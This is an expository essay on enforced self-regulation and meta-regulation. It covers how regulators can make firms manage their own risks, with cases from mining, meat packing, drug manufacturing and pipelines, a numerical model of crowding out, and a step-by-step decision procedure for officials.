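# Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation: how regulators can strengthen firms' own risk management

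## What it means to regulate a firm's own risk system

Under enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation, the state makes a firm manage its own risks and then checks how well it does so. A mining company or a meat packer, for example, has to work out what could go wrong, choose its controls and employ people to see that the controls work. A public agency examines these arrangements and can step in, or punish the firm, when they fail. Governments have tried versions of this in American mines, Australian workplaces and British railways. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, think that these schemes mostly arose independently, with little analysis of what they had in common.

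Coal mining illustrates the difference from ordinary inspection. Around 1980, falling roofs killed more American miners than any other kind of accident. A regulator can send an inspector underground to check that the roof bolts are in place and close enough together. If the inspector finds a gap, he writes a citation and the company puts in the missing bolts. Or the regulator can send someone to find out why the company thinks the roof is safe: who studied the rock and chose this kind of support, who checks the roof before a shift goes in, and what happens when that person sees a crack.

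*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes how the US Mine Safety and Health Administration let mine operators write some of their own safety rules and do some of their own inspections. An operator could submit its own plan for supporting the mine roof. The agency had criteria for seven types of support, but a company could use a different method if it satisfied the agency's district manager that miners would be at least as well protected. Before each shift, a specially designated miner inspected the working areas, put up danger signs where needed, and recorded any hazards in a book kept at the mine. Government inspectors read the book and cited the company only for recorded hazards it had not dealt with.

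An approved plan had the force of law. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for violating such a plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had approved.

One coal mining official told Braithwaite that weak plans lay behind the country's last four major disasters, but Braithwaite thought the companies had carried out their overall safety plans badly. A missing bolt can be a sign of a weak plan, a sign of poor execution, or just an isolated fault, and an inspector who only counts bolts will not find out which.

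### Means, results and management

Coglianese and Lazer sort a regulator's three basic choices by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Technology-based regulation prescribes the means, such as the type of roof bolt. Performance-based regulation prescribes the result and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to analyse its hazards and set up a system for controlling them.

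Rules about means are easy to check, but the same rule has to fit every firm. Braithwaite gives the example of Australian meat packing houses. Health officials wanted the floors washed regularly to keep the meat clean, but safety officials wanted them dry because people were walking on them with knives. The two agencies could not agree, partly because any compromise with one plant would set a precedent for the rest. A plant that wrote its own floor-washing rule with its workers might have found a solution that neither agency could offer to the whole industry.

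Regulating by results is attractive where the results can be counted. A presidential commission on coal found that Westmoreland Coal had 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours in its 29 underground mines, while United States Steel had 3 in its 28. Braithwaite suggested that Congress could use figures like these to set a target. The agency would approve a company's rules only if it expected fewer than six such injuries per 200,000 hours under them, a rate that five of the twenty largest producers already beat. Westmoreland and United States Steel worked under the same federal safety law, so the law alone cannot explain the sevenfold gap. Geology may explain part of it, but it is hard to believe that management played no role.

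Other results are too rare to count, or nobody can see them in time. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. A rule against such accidents is of little use if nobody can detect a breach until the accident happens. In its 1992 rule on highly hazardous chemicals, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration therefore required each firm to study what could go wrong in every process, rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk, write operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies, and audit its own compliance every three years. The firm largely decided what the procedures contained.

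The Federal Communications Commission once took this approach almost to its limit. It was worried about popular songs that promoted illegal drugs but did not want to define what counted as promotion. So it required each station to have a responsible employee listen to doubtful records before they aired.

### Who manages risk inside the firm

An official who checks a firm's risk management has to distinguish between the parts of the firm involved in it. Auditors and bank supervisors commonly describe a company's risk management as three lines. The first is the operating managers, who run the mine or the production line and carry the risks of doing so. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits, challenge the managers and report what they find. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. The internal risk function, meaning the people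 who identify, challenge, limit and report risks without running the business, sits mainly in the second line.

Braithwaite saw much the same arrangement in drug companies, under other names. Plants had production managers, and quality control staff who could refuse to pass a batch. Some of the more reputable companies also had a compliance group at headquarters that audited the subsidiaries. These auditors were not popular, and a production manager in Guatemala told Braithwaite they were "a pain in the ass". At one Australian subsidiary of an American firm, the group came unannounced twice a year, usually with three inspectors who stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the employees knew in advance. One plant in a well-run company is no guide to the industry, but this example shows why a regulator might prefer to improve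 the internal inspectors rather than compete with them.

A government can also require such a unit by law. In 1978, after allegations that drug companies had been replacing test animals that fell ill, the US Food and Drug Administration required every drug-testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that sent status reports to the study director and the company's management. Managers could no longer use ignorance of a violation as a defence, because not knowing was itself an offence. The agency was regulating how bad news reaches management, since in many companies it gets lost on the way up.

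### Auditing the system and testing the product

Outside inspectors can test a product directly, such as a roof, a carcass or a pill, or they can do a system audit, which examines how the firm finds and controls its risks.

American meat regulation has moved towards overseeing plants' own risk systems while keeping direct inspection. By law, Department of Agriculture inspectors examine carcasses in the plant by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff". Microbes are hard to detect that way. In 1996 the department ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a scheme that Coglianese and Lazer describe step by step. The plant draws a flow chart of everything that happens to the food after it arrives and lists the hazards at each stage. It then identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable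 level, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how often to check each limit. If a reading falls outside the limit, the plant must find and correct the cause and keep the affected food off the market. The plant records all of this, and the inspector can read the records.

Inspectors can thus check whether the plant found the right hazards and acted on its own readings. They may also take samples and make their own measurements, and a plant that ships contaminated food is in violation even if its records look good.

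A quality assurance manager at a drug company gave Braithwaite an example of how different the two checks can be. The laboratory tested the product for strength, and the results routinely came out at full strength. The manager suspected that if a test ever came out at 80 per cent, the staff would assume it was an error and write down 100 without retesting. So the manager occasionally slipped in some understrength product to see whether they would catch it. More tests of the ordinary product would not have shown whether the laboratory would report a bad sample, since there was probably nothing wrong with that product. Braithwaite added that government inspectors had no legal authority to plant samples like this.

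Either check has an obvious weakness on its own. An inspector can learn little about next month's production from a clean sample, or about the meat itself from tidy records. Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to spend most of their time on the internal compliance group, ensuring it was independent and auditing how efficient and tough it was. But he also wanted some direct inspection of the workplace, partly to find out whether the group was missing things.

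### Where the designs came from

In 1972, Lord Robens's committee on workplace safety in Britain argued that the main responsibility lay with those who create the risks and those who work with them. In 1982, Braithwaite proposed a legal form for the idea that firms should do more of the work. He started from the premise that the state could never afford enough inspectors, while companies had the knowledge and access but lacked the will. Under his proposal, the state would enforce rules that the company had written and would also require the company to enforce those rules itself, under public supervision. He found examples of each half in existing law, but no complete scheme that combined them.

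Once the state has ratified a firm's own commitments, breaking them can be an offence even when the result is acceptable. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that departed from the specifications in its own approved application for an emissions certificate. Chrysler had argued unsuccessfully that it should not be penalised because the cars still met the federal limits on emissions.

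Ten years later, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) reworked the article as one chapter of a larger theory in *Responsive Regulation*. They point out that the self-regulation is "enforced" in two senses, because the state obliges the firm to do it and can enforce the resulting rules. They also present the design as a middle step between leaving an industry alone and commanding it in detail. The book is best known for its enforcement pyramid, which runs from persuasion up to loss of licence. Two other additions matter for anyone drafting a scheme. Public interest groups would take part along with the agency and the firm; in a factory that could mean the union. The state could also write a standard set of rules as a default, from which a firm could depart by getting its own rules approved. A small company could take the default and avoid having to write its own rules. If the default is strict, larger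 companies have a reason to propose rules better suited to them.

Parker (2002), in *The Open Corporation*, examined self-regulation from inside the company and argued that law and regulators should concentrate much more on "meta-regulating" it. In her account, a firm first commits itself to responding to a public concern, then acquires the skills and knowledge to do so, and finally builds the purpose into its routines. A firm can stall at any of these phases, so regulators and outsiders have to keep up the pressure throughout. The "open" corporation is one that employees, neighbours and campaigners have access to, and whose decisions they can contest. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, complains that later writers and regulators often dropped the role of outsiders and reduced the idea to a private arrangement between one agency and one firm, in which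 the agency manages the firm's risk management. Her complaint is fair as a reading of her book, but the narrower version is a widespread practice and needs a name too.

Coglianese and Lazer came from the study of policy instruments and asked when a duty to plan works better than the alternatives. Their definition is the loosest of the four. They say that management-based regulation "resembles" enforced self-regulation, but it does not depend on agency approval. American meat plants, for example, do not need approval for their hazard plans. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, a firm that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must produce a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but the firm does not even have to carry the plan out. Braithwaite would probably not have counted this as enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer treat it as a weak form of management-based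 regulation, on the theory that a firm that has had to look for savings will adopt some of them.

Later writers have tried to clarify these terms but still use them differently. Gilad (2010), in *It runs in the family*, groups enforced self-regulation, management-based regulation, meta-regulation and a few others under "process-oriented regulation", which lets organisations adapt regulation to their circumstances and holds them accountable for their systems of self-regulation. Gilad distinguishes meta-regulation as the type most concerned with learning. It should work best where regulators are unsure what to require or where non-compliance has become entrenched, but it needs a highly capable regulator, a stable agenda and political support, a combination Gilad regards as rare. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, treats "meta-regulation" and "management-based regulation"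 as two names for one strategy, deliberately inducing firms to create their own internal rules. *What is meta-regulation?*, a page on the website of Fiona Simon's book *Meta-Regulation in Practice*, describes the best-known meaning as a firm submitting its own approach for approval, which is close to Braithwaite's 1982 proposal. The page's preferred meaning is wider and also covers third parties and market pressure.

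Meta-regulation is most simply used as the broad term for any regulation aimed at how a firm regulates itself. Coglianese and Nash use it this way in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* when they write that management-based regulation puts government in the role of a "meta-regulator". Enforced self-regulation is then a demanding form of meta-regulation in which the firm writes the rules, the agency approves them and the courts can punish violations. Management-based regulation is a firm's legal duty to analyse, plan and manage, whether or not the agency must approve the result.

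### Voluntary codes and delegated tasks

Regulating a firm's own risk system is different from trusting the firm. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) treats the two as separate alternatives to command-and-control regulation, in which government takes away a firm's discretion and threatens sanctions. Braithwaite argues against purely voluntary self-regulation because a company that is able to regulate itself may not be willing to. Left to itself, a company will stop violations that cost it money and many that don't affect its profits. It may even accept a short-term loss to show its staff that the rules are serious; one drug company threw away a slightly overstrength batch for this reason, although the government would probably never have noticed. Beyond such cases, he expects companies to ignore the advice of their own compliance staff, and that is where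 the public most needs the law.

These designs are harder to distinguish from the delegation of public tasks. In the simplest kind of delegation, a private body does the state's work of overseeing others. The National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected its member firms for violations of federal securities rules, and in 1968 it reached 45 per cent of them. In 1969, government inspectors reached 5.5 per cent of the dealers who were not members. These figures don't measure how thorough the inspections were. A mining company that props up its own roof is doing something different, because it was already responsible for the roof. Yet Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation a form of subcontracting, in which the firm takes over part of the work of legislator, inspector and judge.

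In Ayres and Braithwaite's version of enforced self-regulation, the state does not hand over full control. It still decides whether the rules are good enough, audits the people who apply them, and can prosecute. If the state lacks those powers or doesn't use them, the system is just voluntary self-regulation with government approval. Governments face a standing temptation to let this happen. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a legislature short of money may choose self-regulation even where it costs more overall than public inspection, simply because firms pay for it and the cost does not appear in the budget.

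### Crowding in and crowding out

Outside checks may lead a firm to invest more in its own risk management (crowding in) or less (crowding out). Crowding out can happen even under a well-designed regime.

Braithwaite's interviews include clear examples of the second. A senior Australian executive of an international drug company said that if the company fudged a research result, it was up to the Health Department to find out: "It's not our responsibility. That's their job." An American executive admitted that when colleagues could not agree whether a drug was safe, they sometimes let the Food and Drug Administration decide. His company had stopped making these hard decisions itself because an outside body would make them, though nobody was cheating. An agency can also discourage effort by taking the credit. In 1979 SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, recalled 1.2 million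 bottles and treated the employee who had found the problem as something of a hero. According to its executives, the government then issued a press release implying that the agency had discovered the fault and forced the recall.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Braithwaite discusses, observed that managers often cannot get their own orders obeyed. Workers resist safety helmets and air-filter masks, and compliance is best when the manager can say that the government insists. An outside rule then lends authority to people inside the firm who already wanted the precaution. Braithwaite also expected companies to be more committed to rules they wrote themselves, and officials at the mine safety agency told him that they rarely had to cite a company for breaking special standards it had asked for. This suggests that he was right, but the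 same officials had approved those standards, and citations can also be rare because inspections are.

These stories show that both effects are possible, but not how common either one is or what determines which one occurs. Product tests might crowd out a firm's own risk management because the firm can rely on the tester. System audits might crowd it in because they demand the firm's own effort, but a firm can also respond to an audit with paperwork. It hires people to write plans and fill in records, and its spending on "risk management" goes up, but the roof is no safer. This is called ritualism, and it looks the same as crowding in when measured by spending alone.

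Gilad's review of the research found that process-oriented regulation tends to improve organisations' performance, though the effect varies. But performance can improve because inspectors catch more mistakes, even while the firm's own ability to catch them stays the same or declines. Such a firm is in trouble when the inspectors stop coming or can't keep up with the technology. The evidence therefore has to show whether an outside check on a firm's risk system makes the firm better at finding and controlling its own risks than it would have been without the check, and whether fewer people come to harm as a result.

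## Deciding whether to rely on firms' own risk systems

An official who can order a firm to manage its own risks can usually order something simpler, such as a particular valve or a limit on emissions. Coglianese and Lazer compare these options by what the government has to find out to use each one. If the government could get information effortlessly, any of them would work, because it could specify all the equipment in detail, set an exact tax on each kind of harm, or immediately judge every firm's plan. In practice, officials have limited time and money, and firms can learn some things much more easily than regulators can.

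### When to require management

Rules about results require the regulator to measure either the result or a good proxy for it. For instance, officials can calculate how much carbon dioxide a plant emits from what goes into the plant, without putting a detector in the chimney. Rules about means suit industries where most firms work in similar ways and the technology changes slowly, because the government can pay once to find a good method and require it everywhere.

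Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely. They also assume that a firm can work out how to reduce the harm more cheaply than the government can. Food processing meets all three conditions. Laboratory tests for microbes take time, and a plant sometimes has to ship perishable food before the results arrive. Even among fruit juice processors, the US Food and Drug Administration observed when it wrote a rule for them, no two had the same source of ingredients, the same technique or identical premises. The people who run a production line every day also know things about it that a visiting inspector would miss.

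These conditions describe single hazards better than whole industries. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report from an expert committee of the US National Academies, shows this with pipelines, where the same pipe comes under all three kinds of rule. Engineers understand how the outside of a steel pipe corrodes, and a weak electric current prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so American and Canadian regulators require the current. A pipe can also split if the pressure is too high, so the US regulator has a formula for the maximum safe pressure but lets the designer choose the steel and the thickness of the wall. People can also hit the pipe while digging, and that danger depends on whether the pipe runs under a farm, a factory or a housing estate. Every operator must use a system that lets people call before they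 dig, and must also write its own programme for preventing damage, which might include patrols, protective casing or a publicity campaign.

Splitting a problem into parts works less well when the danger comes from how the parts interact. In 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators criticised the American offshore rules as a set of narrow commands about individual risk factors that missed the dangers arising from how crew and equipment interact. The government then required every offshore operator to set up a safety management system for its whole operation, but kept many of the specific rules.

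The case for relying on firms' own risk systems is still mostly theoretical, because disasters are too rare to show whether requiring such systems prevents them. The Transportation Research Board committee knew of only one study that could support a causal claim. In that study, Lori Bennear (2007) compared more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants and estimated that state laws requiring plants to plan how to reduce pollution cut toxic emissions by about 30 per cent. After six years the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Coglianese and Nash (2005) had already warned, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main form of environmental protection. Officials should probably expect a real gain that fades, and should hesitate to remove specific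 rules that work.

### Whether the firm is able and willing

Even where the hazard suits this approach, the firm must be capable of managing its own risks. When the US pipeline regulator extended its risk-management requirement to local gas networks, it brought in hundreds of small utilities with few engineers. Many said the requirement was impractical and that they preferred rules specifying what to do. The hazard was still significant despite their size, because their networks run close to people's homes. The regulator worked with small operators on a computer program called SHRIMP (Simple, Handy, Risk-Based Integrity Management Plan) to help them comply.

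Help of this kind is the natural response to a firm that is willing but unable to manage its own risks. The regulator can also give the firm specific rules, if it knows what they should be. If the hazard is so complicated that only a capable firm could understand it, the regulator cannot write useful rules and should refuse permission for the activity until the firm has hired people who can manage the hazard.

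A firm's willingness depends partly on what it expects to find. Coglianese and Lazer separate the firm's decision to study its hazards from its later decision to act on the findings. When both pay for themselves, the government need only publish guidance. When a firm would profit from the findings but does not expect enough from them to justify looking, the government need only require it to plan, not to carry out the plan. The Massachusetts toxics law works this way. In one survey of plants under the law, about 80 per cent reported carrying out at least some of the projects their planning had identified.

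The difficult firms to regulate are those that would gain from planning but not from acting on everything they learned. Forcing them to carry out their plans can stop them from planning at all. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. On average the study is worth $100,000, so the firm will pay up to that much for it. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to do it at a cost of $2 million. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would choose not to do it. A regulator who forces firms to act on what they learn therefore has to require the study too, and has to see the data behind it.

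Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a firm without enough reason either to plan for risks or to follow through on its plans. A meat plant loses little from food poisoning that nobody can trace to it. Managers may also gamble that an accident will not happen while they are in charge, and a large enough accident can bankrupt a firm before it has paid for the damage. The regulator must then enforce both planning and follow-through. Some firms will still try to avoid the requirements. The Transportation Research Board describes small companies that stored hazardous chemicals off site, sometimes in unsafe conditions, to stay under the threshold for a risk management plan.

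The best reason to rely on a firm is that it can see hazards that an inspector cannot, but those are also the hazards it can leave out of its plan with the least risk of being caught. Coglianese and Lazer recognise this problem and suggest protecting whistleblowers and having some of the data measured independently, but neither step removes it.

The regulator needs staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, yet a 2002 review by congressional auditors found that they could judge only whether a plant was following its hazard plan, not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it might take up to five more years to review all the plans. British and Norwegian offshore regulators replaced inspectors who worked from checklists with engineers who could discuss a plan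 with the operator and suggest improvements. These regulators had fewer than 500 installations to oversee, while the American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities.

The Transportation Research Board advises that if the firm or the regulator lacks the necessary capacity and cannot acquire it, the regulator "should be concerned" that this form of regulation will disappoint. This warning is mild, since without that capacity the arrangement is close to voluntary self-regulation.

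### When an outside test replaces the firm's own work

If a capable firm already manages its risks, a regulator can reduce safety by adding a test of the product, as a hypothetical example shows.

A firm makes products that each have a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If it releases a flawed product, it loses 30 (in thousands or millions of dollars, say) in compensation, recalls and lost customers, so its expected loss is 6 per product. For 3 per product, it can run internal checks that find 80 per cent of the flaws in time to fix them. Only 4 per cent of products then ship with a flaw, and the expected loss falls to 1.2. The checks save 4.8 and cost 3, so the firm runs them.

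Now a public laboratory starts testing every product for free. It catches 70 per cent of the flaws that reach it, and the firm can fix those at no cost. Without internal work, 6 per cent of products ship with a flaw and the firm expects to lose 1.8. With the work, those figures fall to 1.2 per cent and 0.36. The work now saves only 1.44, less than half of what it costs, so the firm drops it. The share of flawed products on the market rises from 4 per cent to 6 per cent, which leaves the public worse off even though the laboratory has done its job.

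One remedy is to make failing the test expensive. Suppose that each flaw the laboratory catches delays the product and costs the firm 20. A flaw that reaches the laboratory now costs the firm 23 on average, because it has a 70 per cent chance of being caught, which costs 20, and a 30 per cent chance of being missed, which costs 30. The internal work stops 16 flaws per hundred products from reaching the laboratory, so it saves 16 per cent of 23, or 3.68, per product. The work costs only 3, so it is once again worth doing.

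The regulator can also audit the internal work. Without the cost of delay, the work saves the firm 1.44 and costs it 3, so the firm loses 1.56 by doing it. If an audit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting that the work is missing, the fine must be at least twice that loss, or 3.12. A fine of exactly 3.12 leaves the firm indifferent, so a sensible regulator would set it higher.

| Arrangement | What the internal work saves the firm | Does the firm do it? | Products shipped with a flaw |
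|---|---|---|---|
| No outside test | 4.80 | Yes | 4% |
| Free outside test | 1.44 | No | 6% |
| Outside test, each flaw caught costs the firm 20 | 3.68 | Yes | 1.2% |
| Outside test, plus an audit with a fine of 3.12 | 3.00, including the fine avoided | Just worth it | 1.2% |

### What would change the result

The example assumes that the firm knows all these numbers, cares only about money, and does the internal work either fully or not at all. It also assumes that the laboratory catches 70 per cent of flaws whether or not the firm has checked first, and that a released flaw costs the firm 30 even if the laboratory passed the product. Several of these assumptions strongly affect the result.

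The quality of the test matters most. If the laboratory catches no more than 37.5 per cent of flaws, the firm still has enough reason to look for flaws itself. If the laboratory catches more than 80 per cent, it does better than the firm did alone, so customers are safer even though the firm has stopped looking. Tests between those figures leave customers worse off. If the laboratory catches 40 per cent of flaws, for example, the firm stops looking and 12 per cent of products ship with a flaw, three times as many as with no laboratory. Even if the test is excellent, a firm that has disbanded its own team will ship flaws in 20 per cent of its products if the laboratory closes.

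Being caught also has to cost the firm enough to keep it working. With the original test, that means a delay must cost about 14 per flaw. At 20, the firm keeps working but still gains less from the work than it did before the laboratory opened. The test strengthens the firm's motive only if failing it costs the firm more than releasing a flaw.

That can happen when customers cannot trace the harm. Suppose a released flaw costs the firm only 10, because few people find out who made the product. Internal work would save 1.6, less than it costs, so the firm does none and 20 per cent of its products ship with a flaw. Once the laboratory opens and publishes its results, each flaw it catches costs the firm 25 in lost business. Internal work now saves 3.28, more than it costs, so the firm starts doing it. This crowding in should be most likely in industries like food, where the harm is real but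 hard to trace to a firm. Publication also gives the firm a strong reason to hide flaws from the laboratory, so the test has to be compulsory and hard to cheat.

The result also depends on which flaws the laboratory catches. If the firm would have found them all anyway, the internal work saves only 0.6, and doing both still leaves 4 per cent of products with a flaw. A regulator gets more from a test that looks for flaws the firm is likely to miss. If courts or customers accept the laboratory's approval as an excuse, a released flaw costs the firm less than 30, and the firm has even less reason to do the internal work.

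The audit may produce only ritualism. Suppose the firm can fake its records for 0.5 and the fakes always satisfy the auditor. Doing the real work leaves the firm 1.56 worse off than skipping it, so faking is cheaper, and a higher fine won't change that unless auditors can recognise fakes. According to the Transportation Research Board, people in the offshore industry call this kind of faking "pencil-whipping".

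### Control and willing effort

So far we have assumed, like Coglianese and Lazer's model and most of the economics of deterrence, that the firm cares only about money. But people also do careful work because they think it is right or take pride in it, and checking on them can weaken those motives. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player, the principal, benefits from the work of another, the agent. Before the agent chose how much to do, the principal could impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal did so, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. Principals' earnings did not consistently rise or fall as control got tighter.

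The flaw example can produce a similar pattern. Suppose the managers are proud of their internal work and would give up 2 to keep doing it properly. They continue after the free laboratory opens, because 2 plus the saving of 1.44 is more than the work's cost of 3. The regulator then introduces an audit with a 50 per cent chance of detecting missing work and a fine of 2. If the managers take this as an insult and lose all their pride in the work, their only remaining reasons to do it are the saving of 1.44 and avoiding an expected fine of 1, which together are less than 3. They stop, and the share of flawed products rises from 1.2 per cent to 6 per cent. A fine above 3.12 would make them resume the work, so in this example a mild audit is worse than either a tough one or none.

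The experiment does not show that regulators should leave proud firms alone. Some attempts to repeat it have found only small losses, and a minimum that both players have agreed on often does no harm. The finding about agreed minimums gives some support to Braithwaite's idea of letting a firm propose its own rules. The experiment may also apply less well to companies than to individual players, because a company cannot feel insulted, although its engineers can.

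A regulator has little influence over much of the motivation that matters inside a firm. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, found that one company's mines interpreted and applied the same safety system differently, and they looked to trust between workers and managers to explain why some did better. In a second case, management-based regulation from outside failed to change what people did at the mine. A regulator cannot make miners believe that a reporting system it requires is safe to use. Being friendlier does not solve this problem either. *Regulation and the role of trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) reports that mine inspectors in New South Wales who only gave advice risked capture by the industry, and that a turn to tough deterrence could be just as counterproductive.

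### A decision procedure

An official can put these considerations in order:

1. List the ways in which the activity could cause serious harm, and take each one separately. If most firms can use the same proven safeguard, require it. If the regulator can measure a result that is closely tied to the harm, set a limit on it.
2. For the hazards that remain, ask whether firms understand them better than the regulator does, or could learn about them more cheaply. If so, consider a duty to manage them. If nobody understands them, a plan will be mostly guesswork, and it is better to pay for research or restrict the activity.
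3. Check that the firm has people who can do the work. If it doesn't, offer help or specific rules, and withhold permission if neither would be enough.
4. Ask what the firm would do if nobody forced it. If it would not study its hazards, require the study. If it would not act on the findings, require both the study and the action.
5. Check that the regulator can hire people who are able to judge the plans and has the power to punish bad ones. If it can't, use specific rules where they exist, and do not count on the firm's system for the rest.
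6. Before adding an outside test, compare what it costs the firm to fail the test with what it costs to release a flaw. If failing is cheap, raise the cost or audit the internal work. Then count the flaws that reach the tester, including those it misses and others discover later. In the example, 4 per cent of products arrive with a flaw while the firm is doing its own work, and 20 per cent once it has stopped.

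## Writing the duty and approving the firm's plan

An official who decides to rely on a firm's own risk system must still turn that decision into law. Braithwaite proposed a procedure for this in 1982, and other schemes are easiest to describe by the parts of it they omit.

### Braithwaite's procedure

The legislature starts by setting a minimum standard for the plans the agency may approve. Braithwaite suggested several ways to do this for coal mines. Congress could forbid the agency to approve a company's rules unless they offered better safety than existing federal law. It could tell the agency not to accept current industry practice as good enough, since American underground miners were dying at almost four times the British rate. Or it could tell the agency to approve rules with the goal of halving deaths and injuries by a fixed year.

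Each company then writes rules for its own circumstances, and the agency approves them or sends them back if they are too lax. Citizens' groups and other outsiders can comment before the agency decides, which can slow the decision. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of 6 months to approve construction of a nuclear power plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing. Some of that gap may exist because outsiders chose to oppose the most doubtful plants.

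Once the agency has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence. The company must employ its own independent inspectors to enforce the rules, and the inspectors' director must tell the agency if management overrules them. A company might try to avoid liability by writing no rules at all, so Braithwaite suggested punishing that more severely than breaking the rules.

His main example is company accounts. Most countries could prosecute a company whose accounts were not "true and fair", but a company in trouble could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its accounts. A single detailed code would not have suited both a bank and a backyard business. Under his procedure, each company would write its own accounting rules, have them ratified and make them available to investors. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that the company had broken its own rules.

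### What approval gains and costs

Braithwaite lists eleven advantages of enforced self-regulation. The rules would fit each company, change faster, leave room for new methods and cover more hazards. Companies would be more committed to them, would have one rulebook instead of two, and would pay more of the cost of regulation. Company inspectors would catch more offenders and discipline a larger share of them, prosecutors would win more cases, and managers would usually find it easier to obey their compliance staff than to fight them.

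Several of these advantages come from giving up uniform rules. He borrows an argument from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that a stricter standard can make things worse if it drives more firms to ignore it. Imagine ten factories that each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant. With a limit of 50 tonnes, nine comply and one finds it cheaper to risk the fine, so total emissions are 550 tonnes. With a limit of 30 tonnes, only five comply and the total rises to 650. If the agency could set a limit of 30 for those five and 50 for the rest, the total would fall to 450. But the agency would have to know which factories could afford the stricter limit, and every factory has a reason to say it can't.

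The claimed gain in speed is more plausible. When researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, an agency can spend years writing a rule that every industry will accept. Under Braithwaite's scheme, all the companies would have to rewrite their own rules at once, and the willing ones would follow theirs while the agency argued with the others.

He also lists nine weaknesses. The agency would have to approve many more sets of rules, and business might capture the process. Companies would face delay and paperwork. Courts might refuse to treat privately written rules as law, and the law might lose moral force if every firm had its own version. Corporations might gain too much power over their employees, or write rules that evade the spirit of the law. Managers cannot command obedience as well as governments can, and nobody can fully guarantee the independence of the compliance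 staff. He dismisses the worry about managers' authority because the state would back the company's rules. He denies that the scheme would add to corporate power, since companies already discipline their employees and the government could veto the policies they use.

He had some evidence from mining about how much staff time approval takes. Since 1977 the mine safety agency had granted about 600 petitions for special rules, each of which took about three person-days to investigate and approve. Most plans for roofs, ventilation and dust took a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan could take thirty. Approval usually took little staff time, but this was partly because most companies were not proposing anything of their own. About 90 per cent of the dust plans were questionnaires that the agency had supplied and the company had filled in.

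When approval becomes routine, an unusual plan may get the same quick look as the rest. Airlines write operating procedures for each new route, including safe altitudes, and the national aviation authority approves them. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane with 257 people aboard crashed in Antarctica, and the minimum altitudes became a major issue in the inquiry. Braithwaite thought the crash was partly due to a failure to give this route special scrutiny. An agency can approve another New York to London route in minutes, as long as someone notices when a route is unusual and needs closer scrutiny.

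Outsiders can help with this if they are local. Federal officials told Braithwaite that protests by local miners had made the agency reverse its approval of some roof plans, plans that no national campaign would have noticed. For coal dust, however, he wanted a single national limit with no negotiation, because the risk of a cosy local deal was too great.

Braithwaite admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to firms writing rules to suit themselves. Company lawyers would go over every word more carefully than any government employee. He replied that they already exploit general laws, which have more loopholes because they are more complicated, and that business already influences those laws. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association recalled commenting on 60 proposed regulations in a few years. At least a third were never published in final form, and he said every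 one had included a significant part of the association's suggestions. Business influence on government rules makes their comparison with self-written rules fairer, but it doesn't show that self-written rules are harder to evade. Braithwaite left that question to future research.

### Choices for the drafter

A drafter can adopt only parts of this procedure. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) identifies the main drawback of management-based regulation as the difficulty of knowing whether firms are planning responsibly. Specific wording makes this easier. An inspector can check whether a firm has listed every tank and calculated how much would escape from each one far more easily than whether it has "assessed the risk of leaks". But too much detail turns the plan back into a government form, like the dust questionnaires. A sensible compromise is to specify the questions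 a firm must answer and the evidence it must keep, and leave the answers to the firm.

Approval is also optional. Braithwaite describes an American rule that required companies storing oil to write a spill prevention plan. A professional engineer certified the plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed it only if a spill occurred. A company that departed from its plan could still be fined $5,000 a day. The agency didn't have to review every plan, but a bad one could go unnoticed until there was a spill.

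A firm has a reason to put less in its plan if it must carry out everything there, but it can write freely and then do nothing if none of the plan is binding. The law can take a middle course by binding the firm to the measures it chooses and making it explain why it rejected the others.

Publication involves a similar trade-off. It lets outsiders criticise a firm's plan, and Braithwaite wanted a public register of company rules, which would also let small firms copy from larger ones. But drug companies persuaded the Food and Drug Administration that their laboratories' quality inspectors would be less frank if officials and consumer groups could read their findings, so the agency decided not to ask for those reports in routine inspections. A drafter can make a firm's commitments public without releasing all its internal reports about failures.

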